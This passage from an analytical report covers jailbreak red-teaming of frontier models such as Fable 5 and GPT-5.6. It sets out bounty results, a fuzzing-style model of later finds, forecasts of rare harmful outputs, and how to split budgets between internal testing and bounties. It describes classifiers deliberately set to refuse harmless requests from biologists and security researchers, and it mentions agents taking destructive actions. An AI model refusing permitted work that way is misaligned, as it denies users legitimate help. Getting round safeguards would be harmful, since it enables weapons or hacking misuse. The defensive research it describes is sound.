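| Fable 5 (June) | Public bounty | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | 2, each for a single task |
| Fable 5 | Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Fable 5 | UK AISI | A few hours, then about two more days | One that worked on single questions, and later on some steps of longer tasks |
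| Fable 5 | Trajectory Labs | About 10 days | One for attacking a flaw in Firefox, and several for simpler tasks |
| Fable 5 | 10a Labs | About 20 hours | None |
| Fable 5.1 (September) | Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and 6,500 requests | None that produced a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone |
| Fable 5.1 | 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | None |

No one listed in the table found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports thousands of hours of red-teaming on that model, including work by Anthropic's own staff and the US government.

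These results probably make the safeguards look somewhat stronger than they were. People in the public bounty could not automate their attacks on a large scale, as real attackers can. They and most of the contractors also attacked an older model with very similar safeguards instead of Fable 5.

OpenAI reports that in its own tests, its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing no longer work, according to its safety overview. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, according to F41LUR3-F1R57's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026).

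### How much more do users search?

More than a billion people now use AI models. Three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic described it as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Only a tiny share of users look for jailbreaks, but that is still a lot of people.

Suppose 200 million people each send a model five messages a day, and one message in 10,000 is an attempt to get around the safeguards. That makes 100,000 attempts a day, as many as the whole public bounty received. If Anthropic's testers spent 5,000 hours at the bounty's rate of about 100 attempts an hour, they made 500,000 attempts. Users would match that in five days and make 73 times as many attempts in a year. If one message in 1,000 were an attempt, users would make 730 times as many in a year.

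A single research group can also search extensively for vulnerabilities. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), dated six days after Fable 5's release, used hundreds of thousands of automated attempts on the two models, more than the public bounty had received.

Some failures can happen without an attacker. For example, a model might take a destructive action while carrying out an ordinary request. Every message a user sends is a test for failures like this. The users in the example send a billion messages a day, so within a year they would run about 730,000 times as many tests as the developer did.

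### What it costs to halve later finds

The formula c ln(1 + M/n), which comes from fuzzing, gives the number of failures that users find with M tests after the developer has run n. Let R be the ratio M/n. The developer wants to know by what factor, k, to multiply its testing so that users find half as many failures:

1. Multiplying the testing by k cuts the ratio from R to R/k.
2. Later finds halve when ln(1 + R/k) = ½ ln(1 + R).
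3. This means that 1 + R/k = √(1 + R).
4. Solving for k gives **k = 1 + √(1 + R)**.

The last column of this table assumes that the developer now spends $1 million, which buys 5,000 hours at $200 an hour:

| User tests per developer test | Later finds | Testing needed to halve them | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4c | 4.3 times as much | $4.3 million |
| 100 | 4.6c | 11 times | $11 million |
| 1,000 | 6.9c | 33 times | $33 million |
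| 1,000,000 | 13.8c | 1,001 times | $1 billion |

A large developer could afford $33 million, but it might struggle to find enough testers. The work would take 33 times the original 5,000 hours, or about 80 people working full time for a year. Automated attackers could do part of the work.

The public bounty gives a rough estimate of c. Under the logarithmic law, the number of failures that testers have found exactly once stays close to c. If the two successful jailbreaks were each found once, c is about 2, and people searching 1,000 times as hard would find about 14 more. Two is a very small sample, so the number of further jailbreaks could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 50.

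No one found a universal jailbreak in the bounty, but this is also weaker evidence than it seems. It is compatible with a c of up to about 3, and therefore with anywhere from none to as many as 21 later finds.

If c is 2 and the ratio is 1,000, raising the budget from $1 million to $33 million prevents about seven later finds, at an average cost of $4.6 million each. Preventing the last of the seven costs about $13 million. With a ratio of 10, halving later finds prevents only 2.4 of them, but at an average cost of $1.4 million each. Whether either cost is reasonable depends on how much harm each failure would do.

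Testing works much better if there are few failures to find and the developer has already found most of them. Suppose the rarest failure occurs once in every 10n tests, where n is again the number of tests the developer has run. Users with 1,000 times the search power would find every failure the developer missed. But the developer could halve the remaining failures with three times as much testing, and remove 88% of them with ten times as much.

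These calculations depend on several assumptions:

- **Users search in the same way as testers.** In practice they include people with new methods, and they share what works, so the formula probably gives too few later finds.
- **Difficulty is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.** The evidence for this comes from software, and nobody has shown that jailbreaks follow the same pattern.
- **The developer fixes everything its testers find, without causing new failures.** This is often untrue of AI models.
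- **The model and its safeguards don't change after release.** Developers update both, which removes some failures and can add others.
- **All failures matter equally.** A universal jailbreak for biological weapons is obviously worse than a way to get one piece of routine hacking advice.

### How long do experts need to find a universal jailbreak?

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long the institute's experts took to defeat the safeguards of two leading models, released six months apart, with a universal jailbreak that would unlock help with biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than 7 hours for the later one, about 40 times as long. By then, they had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested.

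The rise from about 10 minutes to 7 hours of expert time is a large improvement, but two models can't establish a trend, and biological misuse is one of the areas that developers defend best. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports jailbreak times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The attack is also still cheap at $1,400, up from about $33, if an expert's time costs $200 an hour, although a novice would need far longer.

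The differences between developers are just as large. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to make four models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that this took under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attempts.

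UK AISI attributes such gaps mostly to the effort companies put into building, testing and deploying their defences. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack, and in data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Spending on safety seems to help, but the figures don't separate spending on testing from other safety spending.

Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. In UK AISI's interim results, testers had made partial progress after two or three days, which is roughly consistent with that expectation. UK AISI warned against comparing these times with those from its tests of other models, because it had to adapt its methods to longer tasks.

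People began reporting jailbreaks almost as soon as Fable 5 came out. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed one early claim. Then researchers at Amazon found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government learned of it and imposed export controls three days after the release. This led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone until July 1.

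In this case, outsiders took only days to find a jailbreak that thousands of hours of testing had missed, but it was minor. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. By September, Anthropic still had no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one that is broad, powerful, easy to find and easy to use. A failure can also cost a developer much more than the direct harm it does. Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of sales of its new model over a jailbreak that it considered almost harmless.

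### Can small tests predict rare failures?

A typical safety test uses hundreds or thousands of prompts, while users send billions a day. A failure too rare to appear in the test may therefore happen regularly in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict such failures from how close the test prompts came to causing them.

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so each prompt has some probability of producing a harmful answer, even if the model nearly always refuses. Jones and colleagues forecast the highest probability among a much larger set of prompts:

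1. They take a small sample of prompts and estimate this probability, p, for each one.
2. They convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of how rare such a score is.
4. They extend the line to find the score they should expect from the best prompt in a larger set.

For example, suppose the best of 100 prompts works one time in 10,000, and the best of 1,000 works one time in 100. The number of zeros has halved, from four to two. If it halves again with the next tenfold increase, the best of 10,000 prompts should work one time in 10. A developer that had tested only 1,000 prompts, sampling one answer to each, might have seen no failures.

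Even if no single prompt is likely to produce a harmful answer, the total risk can be high. If people send a million prompts and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

To test their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They based each forecast on 100 to 1,000 of the prompts and checked it against a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, but 72% were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very bad forecasts must account for much of the average error. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

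Forecasting too low is worse for safety than forecasting too high. The method forecast too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute but is less realistic. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. The forecasts were off by an average factor of only about 1.5, and they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the best prompt would work on more than half of attempts.

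The method also helped somewhat in deciding how to spend a testing budget. The researchers used it to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for generating attacks. It picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was more often the better option. When the difference between the two options was very large, the method was right 79% of the time.

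Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on prompt sets up to about 1,000 times larger than the test set. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion would mean extrapolating 1,000 times further. They also drew the test prompts and the later ones from the same source, and their simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model's answers. The method is therefore more promising for failures in ordinary use, where a developer can sample real prompts, than for jailbreaks by determined attackers.

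### More testing or better safeguards?

The case for spending much more before release is strongest for harms that nobody can undo. The stopping rule for fuzzing suggests a budget of about c × V, where V is the net saving from finding a failure early. If c is 2, a developer should spend about $2 million when V is $1 million and about $170 million when V is $100 million. The second figure is less than c × V because, with so much testing, users no longer search vastly more than the developer does. A failure that could contribute to thousands of deaths would justify an even larger budget, although finding each additional failure would be very expensive.

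This argument seems to apply especially to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and can't recall them. UK AISI found that people can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals and switch off its other safeguards, and the developer can't patch copies people already have. Davies reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

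More jailbreak testing would do little to secure open-weight models, because an attacker who can remove the safeguards doesn't need a jailbreak. The developer should instead test what the model can do without safeguards, and withhold the weights if its abilities are too dangerous. The developer may also be able to remove harmful material from the training data. UK AISI describes early evidence that this can prevent dangerous abilities while preserving useful ones, but says it is unclear how well it works in practice.

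The alternative is to test until further testing finds far fewer new problems, then spend on safeguards that stop whole classes of failure, and on monitoring and fast response. Anthropic took roughly this approach with Fable 5. It doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards in the month before launch, and it keeps customer data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

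Better safeguards can reduce failures far more than a modest increase in testing. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 57% of its tasks against Claude Opus 4.8 with that model's usual safeguards, but only 5% against Fable 5, a 91% reduction. At a ratio of 1,000, doubling the testing reduces the number of vulnerabilities found later by 10%. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the safeguards, because Anthropic trained the classifiers on attacks from its own automated systems. Developers also can't simply choose safeguards over testing, since the safeguards are trained on examples from testing.

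Broad safeguards also block legitimate work. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It did the same for biology, explaining that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Users got the model sooner, but with more refusals for biologists and security researchers.

A fast response limits the harm from failures that testing misses. If the harm from a jailbreak is proportional to how long it keeps working, cutting the response time from 14 days to one reduces the harm by 93%. At a ratio of 1,000, the developer would need more than 1,500 times as much testing to reduce the vulnerabilities found after release by the same percentage. But a fast response doesn't help if the developer doesn't detect the jailbreak, or if an attacker needs only an hour to get what they want.

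Software is a weak precedent here, chiefly because a developer often can't fix one failure in a model without affecting its other behavior. A programmer can usually fix a buffer overrun by changing a few lines and leaving the rest of the program alone. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. Some jailbreaks exploit a basic ability of the model, and Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity allows for some that will take a long time to patch. The same prompt may also fail 99 times and then work, which makes it harder to tell whether a fix has succeeded. However, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can update it for every user at once, while a phone or browser stays vulnerable until its user installs the update.

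A developer should therefore set a separate testing budget for each type of harm. V is small for a failure that monitoring would catch and a new classifier could block within a day, so a few thousand hours of testing may be enough. Even one successful attempt to get help with a biological weapon could be too many, so the developer should keep testing for that harm long after testers rarely find new vulnerabilities. It should also be willing to delay the release if testers are still finding universal jailbreaks within hours.

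## How should an AI developer divide its budget between internal testing and outside bounties?

An AI developer should normally pay for both internal testing and outside bounties. It should spend somewhat more on internal testing, because that finds failures before they can do harm. The share should be larger still when a failure would do serious damage before anyone reported it. Getting the split right matters much less than funding both. Public bounties for AI have been cheap, and participants in one of them found a universal jailbreak after an earlier invited test had found none. But they are harder to run than software bounties, partly because a successful report can contain dangerous information.

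### Where the last dollar should go

Internal testing and outside bounties both have diminishing returns, and they find some of the same failures. Outsiders also usually start after release, when users are already exposed. A developer with a fixed budget should move money towards whichever search prevents more expected harm per extra dollar, until the last dollar spent on each prevents the same amount.

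Suppose a developer has $4 million to spend on a new model, and that:

- the model has 60 failures, all equally harmful;
- internal testers could find 40 of them and outsiders could find 40, so 20 are within reach of both;
- each $1 million spent on a search finds half of the failures still within its reach;
- a find before release prevents all of a failure's harm, while a bounty find after release prevents 80% of it.

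The last column of this table counts the total harm from one failure as 1:

| Internal testing | Bounty | Found internally | Found later by outsiders | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $4 million | 0 | 37.5 | 30.0 |
| $1 million | $3 million | 20 | 26.3 | 41.0 |
| $2 million | $2 million | 30 | 18.8 | 45.0 |
| $3 million | $1 million | 35 | 11.3 | 44.0 |
| $4 million | $0 | 37.5 | 0 | 37.5 |

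The best split is about $2.3 million for internal testing and $1.7 million for the bounty, which prevents 45.2 units of harm. Anything from $2 million to $3 million for internal testing comes within 3% of that. Spending everything on internal testing prevents 17% less harm than the best split, and spending everything on the bounty prevents 34% less.

To get the exact answer, let x and y be the millions spent on internal testing and on the bounty. Internal testers can reach A failures, outsiders can reach B, and S are within reach of both. A late find prevents a share t of the harm. The harm prevented is then

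H = A(1 − 2^−x) + t(1 − 2^−y)(B − S + S × 2^−x)

The last bracket contains the failures that only outsiders can reach, plus the shared ones that internal testers missed. Setting the gain from a little more x equal to the gain from a little more y gives

**x − y = log₂[(A − tS) / (t(B − S))]**

In the example this is log₂(24/16), or 0.58, so internal testing should get about $580,000 more than the bounty. The next table changes one assumption at a time:

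| Change to the example | Internal testing | Bounty |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.29 million | $1.71 million |
| 35 failures are within reach of both, instead of 20 | $2.79 million | $1.21 million |
| A late find prevents 40% of the harm, instead of 80% | $3.00 million | $1.00 million |
| Internal testing costs half as much | $1.90 million | $2.10 million |

When internal testing and the bounty find more of the same failures, the best split gives more money to whichever would prevent more harm by itself. Here that is internal testing, because it comes earlier, but it would be the bounty if outsiders could reach far more failures than the developer's staff. As with software, the developer can estimate this overlap from the share of valid outside reports that duplicate internal finds.

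If automation halves the cost of internal testing, a developer with $4 million does best to spend less on it. Internal testing then finds 37 of the 40 failures within its reach instead of 32, and the savings are better spent on the bounty. With a budget of only $1 million, the best amount to spend on internal testing instead rises from $790,000 to the whole budget, because so many easy failures remain. Outsiders can use the same automated tools, though, and if their search also cost half as much, the best split of the $4 million would be close to even.

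In *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024) model a software vendor whose bounty hunters race attackers to find each serious flaw. They find that a bounty raises the vendor's expected profit, but they recommend it in addition to strong internal testing. In their basic model, a vendor with a bounty also releases earlier, because the bounty makes further delay less valuable. They warn that this applies in practice only to vendors that can check reports and ship fixes quickly. The finding would be a bad reason to rush the release of an AI model that could cause permanent harm.

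### What AI bounties have found

In most of these programmes, participants look for a universal jailbreak, and success is measured against a fixed list of forbidden questions. Anthropic's early programmes tested its Constitutional Classifiers, which it trained on examples generated from written rules about what the model may discuss. According to Anthropic, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

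The table's figures for the invited test come from Anthropic, and those for the public challenge come from HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. OpenAI's terms come from its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) and a later announcement (2026). *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes the last entry in the table. A dash means these sources give no figure.

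| Programme | Task | Participation | Rewards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, invited testers | Ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | Up to $15,000 offered | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, public challenge, February 2025 | Eight levels, mainly on the same subjects | 339 people, over 300,000 chats | $55,000 paid to four teams | One universal jailbreak and one borderline case; two teams passed with several separate jailbreaks |
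| OpenAI, GPT-5, from August 2025 | Ten questions on biology and chemistry | – | Up to $25,000 offered | – |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, from April 2026 | Five questions on biology | – | Up to $25,000 offered | – |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 onwards, from July 2026 | A set biology challenge | – | Up to $50,000 offered | – |
| Gray Swan, October 2026 | Hijacking AI agents with instructions hidden in web pages and similar content | – | $300,000 offered | – |

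The public challenge produced a universal jailbreak and the earlier invited test did not, though the effort was probably similar. If each chat counts as one attempt, the challenge's 300,000 chats would take 3,000 hours at the rate in the Fable 5 bounty, about 100 attempts an hour. But the two groups attacked different versions of the classifiers and had different tasks. One universal jailbreak is also very little evidence, because if two equally good searches find one between them, there is an even chance that it comes from the second.

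The challenge was cheap. On the same rough estimate, Anthropic paid about $18 in rewards per hour of searching, not counting the cost of staff and HackerOne's services.

The conditions of a test can matter as much as the number of hours. The private bounty on Fable 5 found nothing, yet UK AISI's testers had some success within hours. According to Anthropic's system card, bounty participants could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after the safeguards blocked them. Anthropic's automated attacker could do this, and a real attacker might too. A bounty that keeps testers from using such ordinary methods can make a model look safer than it is.

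UK AISI also did well against OpenAI's models. In six hours, it found a universal jailbreak for hacking requests in GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before release (Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*). Without results from OpenAI's biology bounties, it is hard to know whether they add much to this expert testing.

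### Keeping skilled people interested

A single large prize can be poor pay for skilled work. If 100 people each spend 20 hours trying to win $50,000, they earn an average of $25 an hour, and only if somebody succeeds. Anthropic had this problem with the private Fable 5 bounty, which was so difficult that the company switched to paying participants by the hour, partly to keep them engaged.

OpenAI doubled its top biology reward in July 2026. This may well help, because Wang and colleagues found that Google's higher rewards attracted new top researchers and more attention from veterans. OpenAI still offers much more for flaws in its ordinary software, up to $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The two rewards cover different kinds of flaws, but someone with the skills to find both has reason to look for software flaws first.

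The supply of testers may also be shrinking. Gray Swan, a company that runs contests for AI developers, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to test the leading models. When its contests began in 2024, the targets were chatbots, and the best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at persuading models to break their rules. Agents that browse the web take more technical skill to test. Gray Swan has added beginners' challenges and certificates, so part of a bounty budget may have to be spent on training testers.

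### Is it a flaw?

A test case that corrupts memory is usually enough to show that a browser has a vulnerability, but an AI developer and a researcher can agree on what a model wrote and still disagree about whether it matters. According to SecurityWeek, when a researcher claimed an early jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from that model and that the rest contained only public information.

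Anthropic's draft severity scale for hacking jailbreaks tries to make these judgments more consistent. Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily others could find it.

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, it gets level 0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used software library. This jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would be level 0 today because every scanner detects it.

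This makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it would work badly for setting bounty rewards. A researcher could lose a reward because another company released a better model during the search. A jailbreak also scores zero on the last point if a trusted reporter keeps it secret, so the researcher could raise its score by publishing it. Anthropic has not said it will set rewards this way, but if it does, it should leave out the last point.

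A fixed list of questions avoids most of these arguments, since a jailbreak either gets detailed answers to every question or does not. But participants then have little reason to report failures the list doesn't cover.

### Dangerous reports, legal risk and floods of spam

To prove that a biological jailbreak works, a researcher has to give the developer answers that nobody should publish. OpenAI therefore selects applicants and makes them sign a nondisclosure agreement. These restrictions reduce the risk of a leak, but some capable people will refuse to sign, and other developers and outside scientists may learn little from the results. Gray Swan uses only models with safeguards in its public contests, but sometimes lets vetted testers attack models without them in private contests.

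Researchers also need to know that a developer won't treat them as attackers. Gal-Or and colleagues mention legal safe harbor, a promise of protection for people who follow the rules, among the attractions of software bounties. Narrow rules limit that protection. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty covered one desktop app, so anyone who found a similar failure elsewhere would have needed another programme to protect them. A developer could promise not to ban or sue anyone who tests a released model in good faith and reports privately, even when it offers no reward. It would still have to investigate what each person had done, because some attackers would claim to be researchers.

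Strict entry rules can also keep out useful people. Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for other companies, reported a 334% rise in its queue of reports over three weeks, and several such companies have introduced deposits, limits on submissions or demands for stronger proof. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, add these burdens to Gal-Or and colleagues' model. Attackers don't submit reports, so the rules deter only people who would have helped.

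In the main example of one theoretical model, stricter entry rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If reading reports costs nothing, the vendor's combined cost of attacks and rewards rises by 9%. The rules begin to save money once reading reports makes up about 13% of the vendor's total cost, though that figure is only illustrative. The break-even point rises with the damage an attack can do, which suggests that a developer worried about biological weapons should pay more staff to read reports before it makes entry harder. Vetting people who will see dangerous material is a separate matter and may be worth losing some researchers.

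### Failures that several developers share

Some jailbreaks work on models from several companies. If a researcher reports one to a single company, the other companies' users remain exposed, but publishing the method would also reveal it to attackers. The company that receives the report could test the method on its competitors' models and warn them privately, although its staff would have to break those models' safeguards to test it.

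Shared failures also lead each company to spend too little on finding them. Suppose that finding a certain jailbreak costs $100,000 and would save each of four developers $50,000. None of them would pay for the search alone, even though together they would save $200,000. One solution is to fund contests jointly, as Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI did when they sponsored Gray Swan's $300,000 in prizes, an average of $75,000 per sponsor.

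A developer can also collect jailbreaks from many models and try them all on each new one. 0DIN, which runs a bounty for AI failures, does this, and claims in *One jailbreak made headlines* that it already had 11 jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 before one researcher's report became news. 0DIN stands to benefit from such claims, and the number doesn't show how harmful the jailbreaks were. An outside partner of Anthropic's tried 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 with harmful hacking requests, and none worked. Both results could be true if 0DIN's jailbreaks were private or unlocked less dangerous answers. Either way, rerunning old jailbreaks costs so little that a developer should do it before paying anyone to look for new ones.

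### Letting outsiders in before release

Much of a bounty's disadvantage comes from its timing. If the outsiders in the example searched before release, they would prevent all of the harm from the vulnerabilities they found, and an even split of the $4 million would prevent 48.8 units of harm instead of 45.2. If finds after release prevented only 40% of the harm, the improvement from searching earlier would be larger, from 39.5 units to 48.8.

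However, a developer usually can't give as many people access before release. Suppose the smaller group could reach only 30 failures, 15 of which the internal testers could also reach. The best split would then prevent 44.4 units of harm. This is slightly worse than an ordinary bounty if finding a failure after release still prevents 80% of its harm, but 12% better if it prevents only 40%. Early access is therefore most valuable for the harms that are hardest to undo.

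The simplest form is to pay invited experts by the hour. They can work with material the developer would never show the public, and they get paid even if they find nothing, so they can try difficult ideas. But there are few of them, and they often have little time. UK AISI was still testing Fable 5's safeguards when Anthropic released the model.

Late changes to the safeguards can also make earlier tests out of date. Trajectory Labs developed its Firefox jailbreak against an earlier version of Fable 5's safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the final one. After UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. A developer should save some of the testers' time for the version it will release.

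A bounty can also open before release. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of safeguards it had not yet deployed. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced a similar test of updated classifiers, with rewards of up to $25,000. The developer still pays only for results, and it can fix what people find before any user is at risk. To avoid revealing the new model, it can test the safeguards on an older one, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, but this can miss failures that depend on the new model's behaviour.

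With staged access, a small group of users gets the model first. Under the logarithmic law, this looks very efficient. If a year of ordinary use amounts to 1,000 times the developer's own testing, users will find 6.9c failures, where c is the constant in that law. A first group that did only 1% as much testing as all users do in that year would find 2.4c, about a third of the total, and far fewer people would be exposed to harm.

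That calculation assumes that the first users search the same way as everyone else. This is plausible for mistakes a model makes during ordinary work, if the developer picks the group at random. It is much less plausible for jailbreaks when the first users are trusted partners, like the organisations that received Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. These partners have little reason to attack the model unless the developer pays them to. The developer also gives up revenue while everyone else waits, and a competitor may release a similar model in the meantime.
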